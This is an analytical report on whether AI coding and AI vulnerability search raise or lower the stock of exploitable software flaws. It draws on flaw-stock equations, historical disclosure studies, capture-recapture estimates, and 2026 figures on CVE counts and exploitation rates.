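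Attackers appear to be getting quicker, which makes the delay riskier. The average time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's analysis in CyberScoop.

But keeping a flaw quiet also becomes riskier if attackers have good search tools of their own. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack through the hidden flaw from 1% to 5%, the risk over five years would be about 23%, and the company would be much safer with publication and a patch after 107 days. Stenberg similarly thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the 45 reports from Anthropic, somebody else would probably have found the same problems.

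## Estimating the net change in the number of flaws

To estimate whether AI raises or lowers the number of exploitable flaws in software that is in use, researchers have to combine the rates at which people and tools add, find and repair them. Any one of these rates alone can be misleading.

### An equation for the stock

Faghani divides a system's flaws into those that nobody has found and those that somebody has found but not yet repaired. Two equations describe how the groups change:

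change in *U* per year = *η* − *d* − *χ*

change in *B* per year = *a* − *r*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *U* | Flaws that nobody has found yet (the latent pool) |
| *η* | New flaws that enter the system each year |
| *d* | Flaws that searchers discover each year |
| *χ* | Flaws that disappear each year before anyone finds them, for example because a developer deletes the code |
| *B* | Discovered flaws waiting for repair (the queue) |
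| *a* | Discovered flaws that join the queue each year |
| *r* | Flaws that people repair each year |

Searchers find more flaws when there are more to find, so *d* = *k* × *α* × *A* × *q* × *U*, where *α* is the effort they put in, *A* is how much of the system is open to attack, *q* is how well their tools and tests cover it, and *k* is how many times faster AI makes the search. The number of flaws that join the queue is *a* = *θ* × *d*, where *θ* is the share of discoveries worth acting on. The team can make at most *μ* repairs a year, so *r* is the smaller of *μ* and the whole queue.

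The share *θ* causes a problem for anyone counting exploitable flaws. The model subtracts every discovery from *U*, including false alarms, which were never in *U*. And if the team decides to ignore a real flaw, it leaves *U* without joining *B*, although attackers can still use it. Both problems disappear if *U* and *d* include only exploitable flaws and every one that searchers find joins the queue. The stock is then *U* + *B*, and adding the two equations gives

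change in stock per year = *η* − *χ* − *r*.

Discovery drops out because finding a flaw only moves it from *U* to *B*. A flaw in the queue stays in the stock until users install a fix, because attackers can still use it. This means *r* has to count installed fixes rather than released patches.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's software holds 1,000 exploitable flaws. Each year 150 new ones enter, and people find and repair 15% of those present at the start of the year, so the total stays at 1,000. Then AI coding doubles the inflow to 300, and AI search triples the share found to 45%. If people repair everything they find within the year, the total falls towards 300 ÷ 0.45, or about 667. If they can make only 250 repairs a year, it grows by 50 a year.

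| End of year | Stock with enough repair | Undiscovered, with 250 repairs | Waiting for repair | Stock with 250 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 850 | 850 | 200 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 722 | 722 | 428 | 1,150 |
| 5 | 683 | 683 | 567 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 668 | 668 | 832 | 1,500 |

The number of undiscovered flaws falls the same way whether or not repairs keep up. A company that sells AI search could truthfully report that its tools find fewer new flaws every year, even as the country's software becomes more dangerous. Better search wouldn't help, because the stock will keep growing until people can make more than 300 repairs a year or programmers add fewer flaws.

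Now suppose AI speeds up the search but adds no flaws. 150 flaws still enter each year, and people can still repair only 250 a year. The queue grows to 200 in the first year and 265 in the second, but the stock falls by 100 a year. The queue can therefore grow whether the stock is rising or falling.

Faghani also gives a formula for how much AI can speed up the search before the repair queue starts to grow. In the example, searchers without AI find 150 flaws a year and people can repair 250, so the limit is 250 ÷ 150, or about 1.7 times the old speed. An overload caused only by faster search is temporary, because once searchers have found most of the old flaws, they can't keep finding more each year than programmers add. An overload can be permanent only if programmers add flaws faster than people can repair them.

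An organisation could estimate most of these numbers from its own records. Faghani suggests measuring *k* by comparing findings from AI-assisted and ordinary testing, *μ* from past repair rates, and *η* from how often the organisation releases software and how many defects turn up afterwards. His own results come from 260 simulated systems, which he describes as a qualitative check on the model, and he hasn't estimated these numbers for a real organisation.

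Even the simulations don't clearly support the abstract's conclusion that, in networks with a few highly connected systems, dividing up the network can limit the spread of a break-in more effectively than faster repair alone. In the reported results for such a network, doubling repair capacity left a lower risk score (0.66) than weakening the connections by 60% did (0.83).

### A break-even rate for vibe coding

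SWE-chat, the collection of recorded coding sessions, provides real figures for part of the equation. Baumann and colleagues counted the scanner warnings that commits removed as well as the ones they added. These are the September 2026 rates per thousand added lines:

| Who wrote the committed code | Warnings added | Warnings removed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
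| Agent and person together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

To keep vibe coding from raising the total number of warnings, other work has to remove 0.39 warnings for every thousand vibe-coded lines. A project that adds 100,000 such lines a year has to remove another 39 warnings, perhaps through a security audit or by deleting old code. If a person would otherwise have written the same number of lines, they would have added a net 8 warnings, so AI accounts for only 31 of the 39. If nobody would have written the program without AI, it accounts for all 39.

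The break-even rate is not very stable. It was 0.24 in the earlier version of the data, because vibe-coded commits added more warnings but also removed far more. The change in the sample may explain part of the difference.

These are also warnings rather than exploitable flaws. About 13% of the added warnings came from a rule that flags JavaScript code for building a file path from unchecked text. An attacker can exploit such code only if they can supply the text and the program then does something harmful with the file.

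If the same share of added and removed warnings were exploitable, the ratio of additions to removals would be the same for exploitable flaws as for warnings, but the numbers would be smaller. With a share of 5%, for example, 100,000 vibe-coded lines would produce a net increase of about two exploitable flaws. But people may fix the dangerous problems first. If 5% of the added warnings and 25% of the removed ones were exploitable, the net increase would be only about one flaw per 300,000 lines. The true increase could be much larger than either figure if vibe-coded programs often lack permission checks and the scanner doesn't detect that they are missing.

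### Whether searching uses up the flaws

The worked example assumes that flaws become harder to find as fewer remain. Security researchers have debated this for more than twenty years. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws was making software noticeably safer, and argued that publishing them might do more harm than good.

His argument depends on the chance *p* that attackers would find a given flaw if the person who discovered it kept quiet. Publication causes attacks on people who haven't installed the fix, with a cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If attackers find the flaw by themselves, they first use it in secret, with a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and the flaw then becomes public and causes the other cost as well. Publication therefore reduces the expected damage only if

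*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p*, the chance that attackers would find the flaw on their own, has to be above 80% for publication to do more good than harm. Attackers are unlikely to find any particular flaw in a program that has a huge number of them, so *p* is small and publication does harm. If a program has few flaws, *p* could be large, and searchers should also find flaws more slowly as fewer remain.

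Rescorla looked for such a slowdown in four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, and found no clear one. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, discoveries declined significantly only for the 1999 group. His most favourable estimate, from data he considered biased towards finding a decline, was that half of the flaws are found in about two and a half years. He concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, but he didn't show that the rate was constant. The counts were small and irregular, and he had no separate measure of how hard people were searching.

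Whelan (2004) answered on a security mailing list with the analogy of a man in a leaking ship who starts to bail, sees that the water isn't going down, and decides to work on the sails instead. This is a good objection to judging repairs by the total number of flaws, because the total might have risen without them. But it doesn't really apply to Rescorla's test, because he followed single releases, which gain no new flaws unless a patch adds one.

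In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD with better data. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported between 1998 and 2005, to the release that first contained each one. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Still, it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models and, using the one that fitted the data acceptably, estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the study.

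They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security, so the result may not hold for other software. They also had no record of the number or skill of the people searching for flaws, and reports could have fallen partly because searchers lost interest. An earlier, smaller study, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), had estimated a faster decline that started sooner, but Ozment later withdrew that estimate in favour of the new one.

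The total number of flaws can rise even while the number of old flaws falls. If the 87 reported old flaws were 67.6% of the original number, OpenBSD started with about 129 and still had about 42 of them at the end. The other 53 reported flaws came from code that developers added or changed during the study. Nobody knows how many more flaws that code contained. If people had found two thirds of them, about 27 remained, and OpenBSD's total fell from 129 to about 69. If they had found only a third, about 106 remained, and the total rose to about 148. The total fell only if people had found more than about 38% of the new flaws. So even for one of the best-studied programs, years before AI coding, the available data are not enough to tell whether the total rose or fell.

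Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both programs, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. But their data contain only flaws found by 2020, so recent releases may look better because people had had less time to search them. In 2026, Mozilla's AI search found flaws that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years and were therefore missing from the earlier data.

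*Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, found no general rise or fall in the number of security bugs across projects, though the number can trend strongly up or down within a single project. An average for all software could therefore hide large decreases in some programs and large increases in others.

### Flaw lifetimes and the age of code

The average lifetime of flaws gives another estimate of how quickly people remove them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated an average of about four years in large open-source projects, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. If a flaw has the same chance of removal at any age, a four-year average means people remove about 22% of existing flaws each year. The 15% in the worked example would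 correspond to an average lifetime of a little over six years.

Real removal is slower than this for two reasons. The lifetimes end when a project repairs its code, not when users install the new version. They also include only flaws that someone has found, so a flaw that stays hidden for 27 years doesn't count towards the average until someone discovers it.

Google's experience with Android suggests that a project can also reduce its total number of flaws by adding fewer new ones while the old ones are gradually found and fixed. Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, but left much of the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Google says this happened because most such flaws are in new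 or recently changed code. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI coding increases the kind of code that has the most flaws. For memory errors, the language the agents use matters a great deal. The pattern may also partly reflect where people look for flaws. Researchers can calculate the flaw density of old code only from known flaws, and AI tools have recently found many old flaws that earlier searches missed.

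### Fewer discoveries or less searching

Most of this evidence uses the number of flaws that people found or fixed, which depends on how hard they searched as well as on how many flaws existed. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, reasoned that fixes should become rarer as flaws become fewer and harder to fix. Using 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and 21 for the web server Tomcat, they found that the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were working on them.

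*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a project may have few known vulnerabilities only because it isn't looking for them. The paper studies OpenSSL, which got much more attention after the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014. It reports that by the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many commits a month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. They had removed flaws that were already there, but a graph of known vulnerabilities would make it look as if OpenSSL had become less safe.

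AI search has the same problem, and the model used also keeps changing. The three AI searches of Firefox, each with a different model, found 22, 271 and 81 flaws. The fall from 271 to 81 is therefore only weak evidence that Firefox is running out of flaws. OpenAI may also have searched less of the code or spent less on the third search.

Curl's results look somewhat more like depletion, since only five of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner described vulnerabilities. But this was one batch, with no earlier run of the same scanner for comparison.

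A proper test would run the same model, with the same instructions and budget, on the same version of a program several times. The number of new findings would probably fall with each run, but this might only mean that the model is running out of flaws it can recognise. If 600 of a program's 1,000 flaws are missing permission checks that the model never detects, its findings will fall to zero with 600 flaws left. To discover this, researchers need a second searcher that finds different kinds of flaws.

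### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

The earlier example of two overlapping searches used a method called capture-recapture estimation. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the first search finds *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, the second finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

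*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m*.

The estimate in the earlier example was 270 flaws, plus or minus about 60. A researcher who repeated both searches a year later could reliably detect only a change of at least about 90 flaws, or a third of the total. Detecting smaller changes would require more searches or a larger sample of programs.

Little is known about how often independent searchers find the same flaw. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion of his paper, Rescorla called the question open and understudied, while another participant said that in his experience, people often find the same bugs. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied more than 200 flaws that their holders had kept secret and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. The figure might be low because the software contained a great many flaws, or because these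 flaws were unusually hard to find. The rate may be higher now that attackers and defenders can run similar models, and a higher rate would weaken Rescorla's case for not disclosing flaws.

The formula assumes that a flaw found by one search is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has 200 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and that each search finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each search finds 180 flaws, and 130 appear in both. The estimate is 249, but the true total is 400.

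This error would matter less if it stayed the same from year to year, since researchers could still see the trend. But AI may change the mix of flaws. Suppose that a year later, AI tools have removed 100 easy flaws on balance and coding agents have added 100 hard ones, so the total is still 400. The two searches now find 110 flaws each, with 67 in common, and the estimate falls to 181. The researcher would wrongly report that more than a quarter of the flaws had gone. Real estimates could go wrong in the same way if AI search mostly removes memory errors while AI coding mostly adds access-control gaps.

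Researchers could reduce the error by estimating the number of flaws of each type separately and by including searchers with different strengths, such as a fuzzer, two unrelated models and a human expert. They could also plant flaws of each type, as DARPA did in its competition, and count how many the searches miss. If the searches found few access-control flaws, this count would show whether the program had few of them or the tools were bad at finding them.

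### What remains to be measured

For software as a whole, nobody has measured the main quantities in the stock equation. The nearest substitutes all leave out something essential:

| Quantity | Nearest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaws that enter (*η*) | Scanner warnings in SWE-chat | Confirmation by attack, and the amount of such code that reaches users |
| Undiscovered flaws (*U*) | Model estimate for OpenBSD's old code | Newer code, other programs and a measure of search effort |
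| Flaws that disappear unnoticed (*χ*) | None known | Searches of code before developers delete or replace it |
| Installed repairs (*r*) | Repair times at companies in the Moody's data | The number of repairs, especially at small organisations |
| AI's effect on search speed (*k*) | The jump in Firefox's monthly fixes | A search with the same effort but without AI |

A sampling study could estimate the change in the number of flaws without separately measuring how many are added and removed. Researchers would draw random samples of major open-source projects, companies' internal programs, small web applications and devices, with permission to test those that aren't public. At least two teams would search each program independently and confirm each flaw with a working attack on the version people run. The researchers would use the overlap between the teams' findings to estimate how many flaws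 remained, then scale the results up to all software of that kind.

Researchers could measure the trend now by searching both the software versions people were running in January 2025 and those in use today. Using the same tools and budget for both would keep them from mistaking better search for worse software. But models may have learned about the old versions' flaws from published advisories, which would make those flaws easier to find and make the old software look worse. To reduce this bias, researchers could count published flaws directly and use the overlap between searches only to estimate the number of unpublished ones.

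The sample would also have to include programs that existed at only one of the two dates. A study that followed the same 500 applications from 2025 would miss every application built with AI since then. It would also need to include applications that have since shut down, because shutting them down removed their flaws from the stock.

The cost seems manageable. An AI search of a small application would cost up to $1,000, based on the earlier estimate for 50 important files, so searching 400 applications twice at each date would cost up to $1.6 million. People would still have to confirm the findings, test the access rules and get permission from the owners. That work would probably cost more than the searches.

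Such a study would estimate how the number of flaws changed in a world with AI. To learn how much of the change AI caused, researchers would also need to trace the flaws to AI-written or human-written code and estimate which programs and repairs would have existed without AI. Giving free AI audits to randomly chosen projects would help with that estimate. If those projects ended the year with fewer flaws than similar projects without the audits, the difference would measure what AI search had added to the work people were already doing.

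## What published vulnerability counts and attack data show

Nobody has carried out such a sampling study, but security organisations publish counts of disclosed flaws and of flaws that attackers use. Both counts rose in 2026, with disclosures rising faster.

### The rise in disclosures

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). The year's total passed 67,000 by mid-September, according to ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the public tracker CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by 14 November, just over twice its total for all of 2025. The last two totals imply a faster pace of about 15,000 a month since mid-September, though they may not come from the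 same tracker.

The National Vulnerability Database takes its entries from the CVE Program, so the two have similar totals. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites an analysis of both sources, with totals of 48,185 vulnerabilities for 2025 and roughly 40,000 for 2024. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast close to 60,000 for 2026, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. If the recent pace holds, the 2026 total will be about 120,000.

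The number of GitHub-reviewed advisories, which cover open-source packages, has risen even faster. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 between 1 January and 23 September 2026, about four times the daily rate of 2023 to 2025, when yearly totals were between 3,376 and 3,693. OpenClaw accounted for only 6% of the 2026 advisories, so it doesn't explain the rise.

Makers of long-established products are also releasing far more fixes. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) gives these figures:

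| Product or company | Fixes in 2025 | Fixes, January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (desktop) | 270 | 3,686 |
| Microsoft (fixes that users must install) | 1,209 | 4,265 |
| Oracle | 1,379 | 3,561 |

These fixes are a closer measure of how many vulnerabilities are removed than CVE counts are, but users still have to install them, and the figures don't show how many of the flaws were new.

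### Why the count can rise while the stock falls

The CVE total, like any count of discovered flaws, can rise because software contains more flaws or because people find a larger share of them. In an invented example, two countries each published 110 flaws last year and 220 this year, and users install a fix for every flaw found. The doubling could have a different cause in each country.

| | Country A | Country B |
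|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flaws that programmers add | 100 | 1,200 |
| Share that searchers find | 20% | 10% |
| Published flaws in older code | 200 | 100 |
| Published flaws in this year's code | 20 | 120 |
| Total published | 220 | 220 |
| Flaws at the end of the year | 880 | 1,980 |

The two countries' totals are identical, but Country A's stock of flaws has fallen by 12% and Country B's has almost doubled. The countries differ in the age of the faulty code. Only 9% of the flaws published in Country A are in code written this year, compared with 55% in Country B.

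Even this breakdown could mislead if searchers concentrated on one kind of code. If Country B's searchers looked only at old programs, they would find only old flaws, even if programmers were adding many new ones. A high share of flaws in new code could also mean that searchers had already found most of the old ones, which is why Stenberg thinks it is a good sign for curl that the flaws people find are increasingly recent. Researchers would therefore need the number of flaws from each year's code and some measure of how hard people searched it.

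No published count of the 2026 CVEs seems to include the age of the code, so the best available clue is the kind of software involved. Czarniak says the surge in AI-discovered flaws is in browsers, operating systems and similar software written in languages that allow memory errors. Much of that code is old, which fits Country A better. But browser makers also add code constantly, and Google's experience with Android suggests that new code has the most memory errors per line.

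CVEs traced to AI-written code are a small share of the total. Even if the number for January were ten times the Radar's figure, the top of Zhao's estimate, it would be little more than 1% of Google's count for that month. But this share is a poor measure of how fast AI-written code introduces vulnerabilities, because it leaves out undiscovered and unpublished flaws.

CVE records often lack the information needed for a better analysis. OSV's entry for the MyTube flaw, for example, lists the commit that introduced it as unknown. In April, the US standards institute NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, stopped fully analysing older entries and moved about 29,000 of them into a "Not Scheduled" category, according to NDTV. CVE records also have no standard label for flaws found by AI, as Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) points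 out.

### Changes in reporting

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase in CVEs. He is well placed to judge, since VulnCheck issues CVE numbers, but nobody can check the claim directly because there is no standard label for vulnerabilities found with AI.

Some of the increase has other causes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished flaws, wider use of GitHub's advisories, and closer attention to neglected open-source projects. The number of organisations that can issue CVE numbers has also grown, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data.

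A single organisation's policy can change the number of published CVEs by thousands. The Linux project began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes, as Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains. Google counted about 5,000 CVEs for the Linux kernel between January 2025 and August 2026 and saw no attacker use any of them as a zero-day, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026).

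A fall in the count can be just as misleading. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip often means the people who publish CVEs were ill or on holiday.

Severity figures depend on who does the rating. Trend Micro reports that the share of CVEs rated critical has roughly halved. But ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that high-risk flaws on Google's own scale rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, and that their share of the total rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.3%. So the extra CVEs aren't all minor, even if many are.

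### How many flaws attackers use

Three organisations publish counts of flaws that attackers have exploited. The last column adjusts for the part of 2026 that each count covers.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVEs (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 2.3 times |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 1.7 times |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November | 1.8 times |
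| Exploited flaws (CISA) | 224 by late November | 324 by 27 November | 1.4 times |

The CISA figures come from a count in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and VulnCheck's total for 2025 comes from VulnCheck (2026). The three organisations' counts of flaws that attackers use differ greatly, but all three rose by less than the number of CVEs did.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the company added 495 exploited flaws to its list in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs rose by 45%. VulnCheck had added another 868 by 13 November, or nearly 200 a month, compared with about 83 a month in the first half. The calmer conclusion that many people drew from the first half may therefore be out of date, though some of the jump could come from older attacks that VulnCheck learned about later.

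In Google's data, the average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026. August had 22, and without it the 2026 average would have been about nine. Exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to nearly seven, which accounts for most of the growth in exploited flaws.

Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to work out flaws from patches and published descriptions. It later found a server running AI agents designed for this, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). The agents compared code from before and after a patch, identified the flaw and wrote an attack. This shows that at least one attacker was trying the method, but not how much of the increase AI caused.

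N-day attacks, which exploit publicly known flaws, can rise even while the number of vulnerabilities in software falls. If software makers publish twice as many fixes and users install them no faster, attackers have more known flaws to choose from, even if the latest versions are safer than earlier ones. Zero-day attacks are a better indicator of undiscovered flaws, and their increase is small apart from one month.

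### Whether AI finds more dangerous flaws

Google identified the CVEs that AI had probably discovered and compared them with the rest. Half of the AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine (remote code execution), compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-discovered flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3–4% of each group were high risk.

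Google attributes most of this difference to where researchers use the tools, which tends to be on important infrastructure and code that controls privileges, where a typical flaw is more serious. A fair test of AI would have people and AI tools search the same programs. But if the flaws AI removes are more serious on average, a simple count understates how much it helps, which supports weighting flaws by the harm they could do.

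Serious flaws also attract attackers once they are public. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let a stranger run commands without logging in. One group of attackers had used it within four days of disclosure, and five more had done so within seven days.

Most AI-discovered flaws have no such history. VulnCheck combined its own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and counted 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that VulnCheck calculated for all flaws. VulnCheck concludes that AI-discovered flaws aren't inherently more likely to be exploited.

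That conclusion is reasonable but weakly supported. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.3% is for a fixed group of recent flaws, while the 1.4% is all the exploited flaws added to the list in six months, including many from earlier years, divided by the number of CVEs published in those months.

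Attackers had also had less time to exploit the AI-discovered flaws. As CyberScoop points out, Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced their search programmes in May. The AI-discovered flaws' share will probably rise as attackers get to more of them.

### How long attackers take

Published figures for the time from disclosure to attack range from months to less than zero. Mandiant's average is minus seven days, according to Czarniak, while VulnCheck's figure fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Three differences in method explain much of the gap:

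1. Mandiant starts counting when the patch becomes available, and VulnCheck when the CVE is published.
2. Mandiant uses a mean, and VulnCheck a median. (CyberScoop called VulnCheck's figure an average, but the report itself gives a median.)
3. They track different sets of attacks, and VulnCheck's includes many flaws that were already years old.

A few flaws exploited long before a patch can pull the mean time to exploitation below zero, even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first used five flaws 90 days before the patch, 10 days before it, and 5, 20 and 40 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus five, and users could have installed a patch before three of the five attacks. Mandiant's mean therefore doesn't show that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists, as Czarniak interprets it.

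VulnCheck's fall from 120 to 80 days also looks less dramatic when broken down. These shares come from the counts in its report:

| First evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The share of the flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer flaws were more than a year old and more were between one month and one year old.

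The median delay could fall from 120 to 80 days without attackers working any faster. Suppose they choose at random among 1,000 flaws published last year and 1,000 published this year. Half of the flaws they use will be from this year. If this year's total is 2,000 instead, two thirds will be, and the median delay will fall even though the attackers still choose at random. Publication grew quickly in 2026, which probably explains some of the actual fall.

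Some attacks begin quickly. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller and saw the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so its owners could only take it off the public internet or replace it.

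The share of flaws attacked within a few days is more useful than either average for deciding how fast to install updates. For estimating whether AI-written code introduces vulnerabilities faster than AI security tools remove them, the delay before an attack matters mainly in comparison with repair times like those in the Moody's data.

### Whether attacks are a fair test of the balance

Chauvin argues that attackers lack the time to use most of the flaws available to them, so attacks might not rise sharply even if AI were adding exploitable flaws much faster than people removed them. If attackers can prepare attacks on only 400 flaws a year, they will use about 400 whether software contains 10,000 suitable ones or 20,000.

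VulnCheck's data give some support to this idea. In the first half of 2026, attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. That is almost the same as VulnCheck's comparison figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), although far more flaws were available. So a steady number of attacks is weak evidence that the stock of flaws is steady. If AI lets attackers prepare more attacks, their number could also rise while the stock of flaws falls.

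The counts also miss many attacks. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it listed. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Google Cloud warns that its zero-day figures may miss some exploitation and can change as investigators discover past incidents.

Better monitoring can therefore raise the count of exploited flaws without any increase in attacks, and so can more complete cataloguing. VulnCheck links much of the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to security companies that began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins (website add-ons). Zero Day Clock says wider access to CVE numbers affected the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones. The WordPress example suggests it affected both.

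The published data may be least complete for the software where AI coding adds the most flaws. If someone breaks into a small shop's AI-written booking system, the owner may never notice. Even if the owner does, the flaw probably has no CVE, so it won't appear in any of these counts. A large increase in attacks on such applications could go almost unrecorded.

Published vulnerability counts also miss some of AI's benefits. Google says that cloud companies routinely fix AI-discovered flaws in their online services without requesting a CVE, so those repairs don't appear in the counts even though they reach every customer at once. Prevented attacks also go unrecorded. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenSSH's developers have seen several cases of a researcher independently finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Attackers might have found some of those flaws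 too, and a quick repair would have stopped them.

Attack data would be more informative if investigators recorded when the faulty code was written and whether a patch was available when the attack happened. Many attacks on flaws that already had a patch would suggest that users were slow to install patches. Many zero-day attacks on recent code would suggest that new flaws were getting past review. If investigators also recorded whether AI wrote that code, they could start to measure how much AI coding contributes to attacks.
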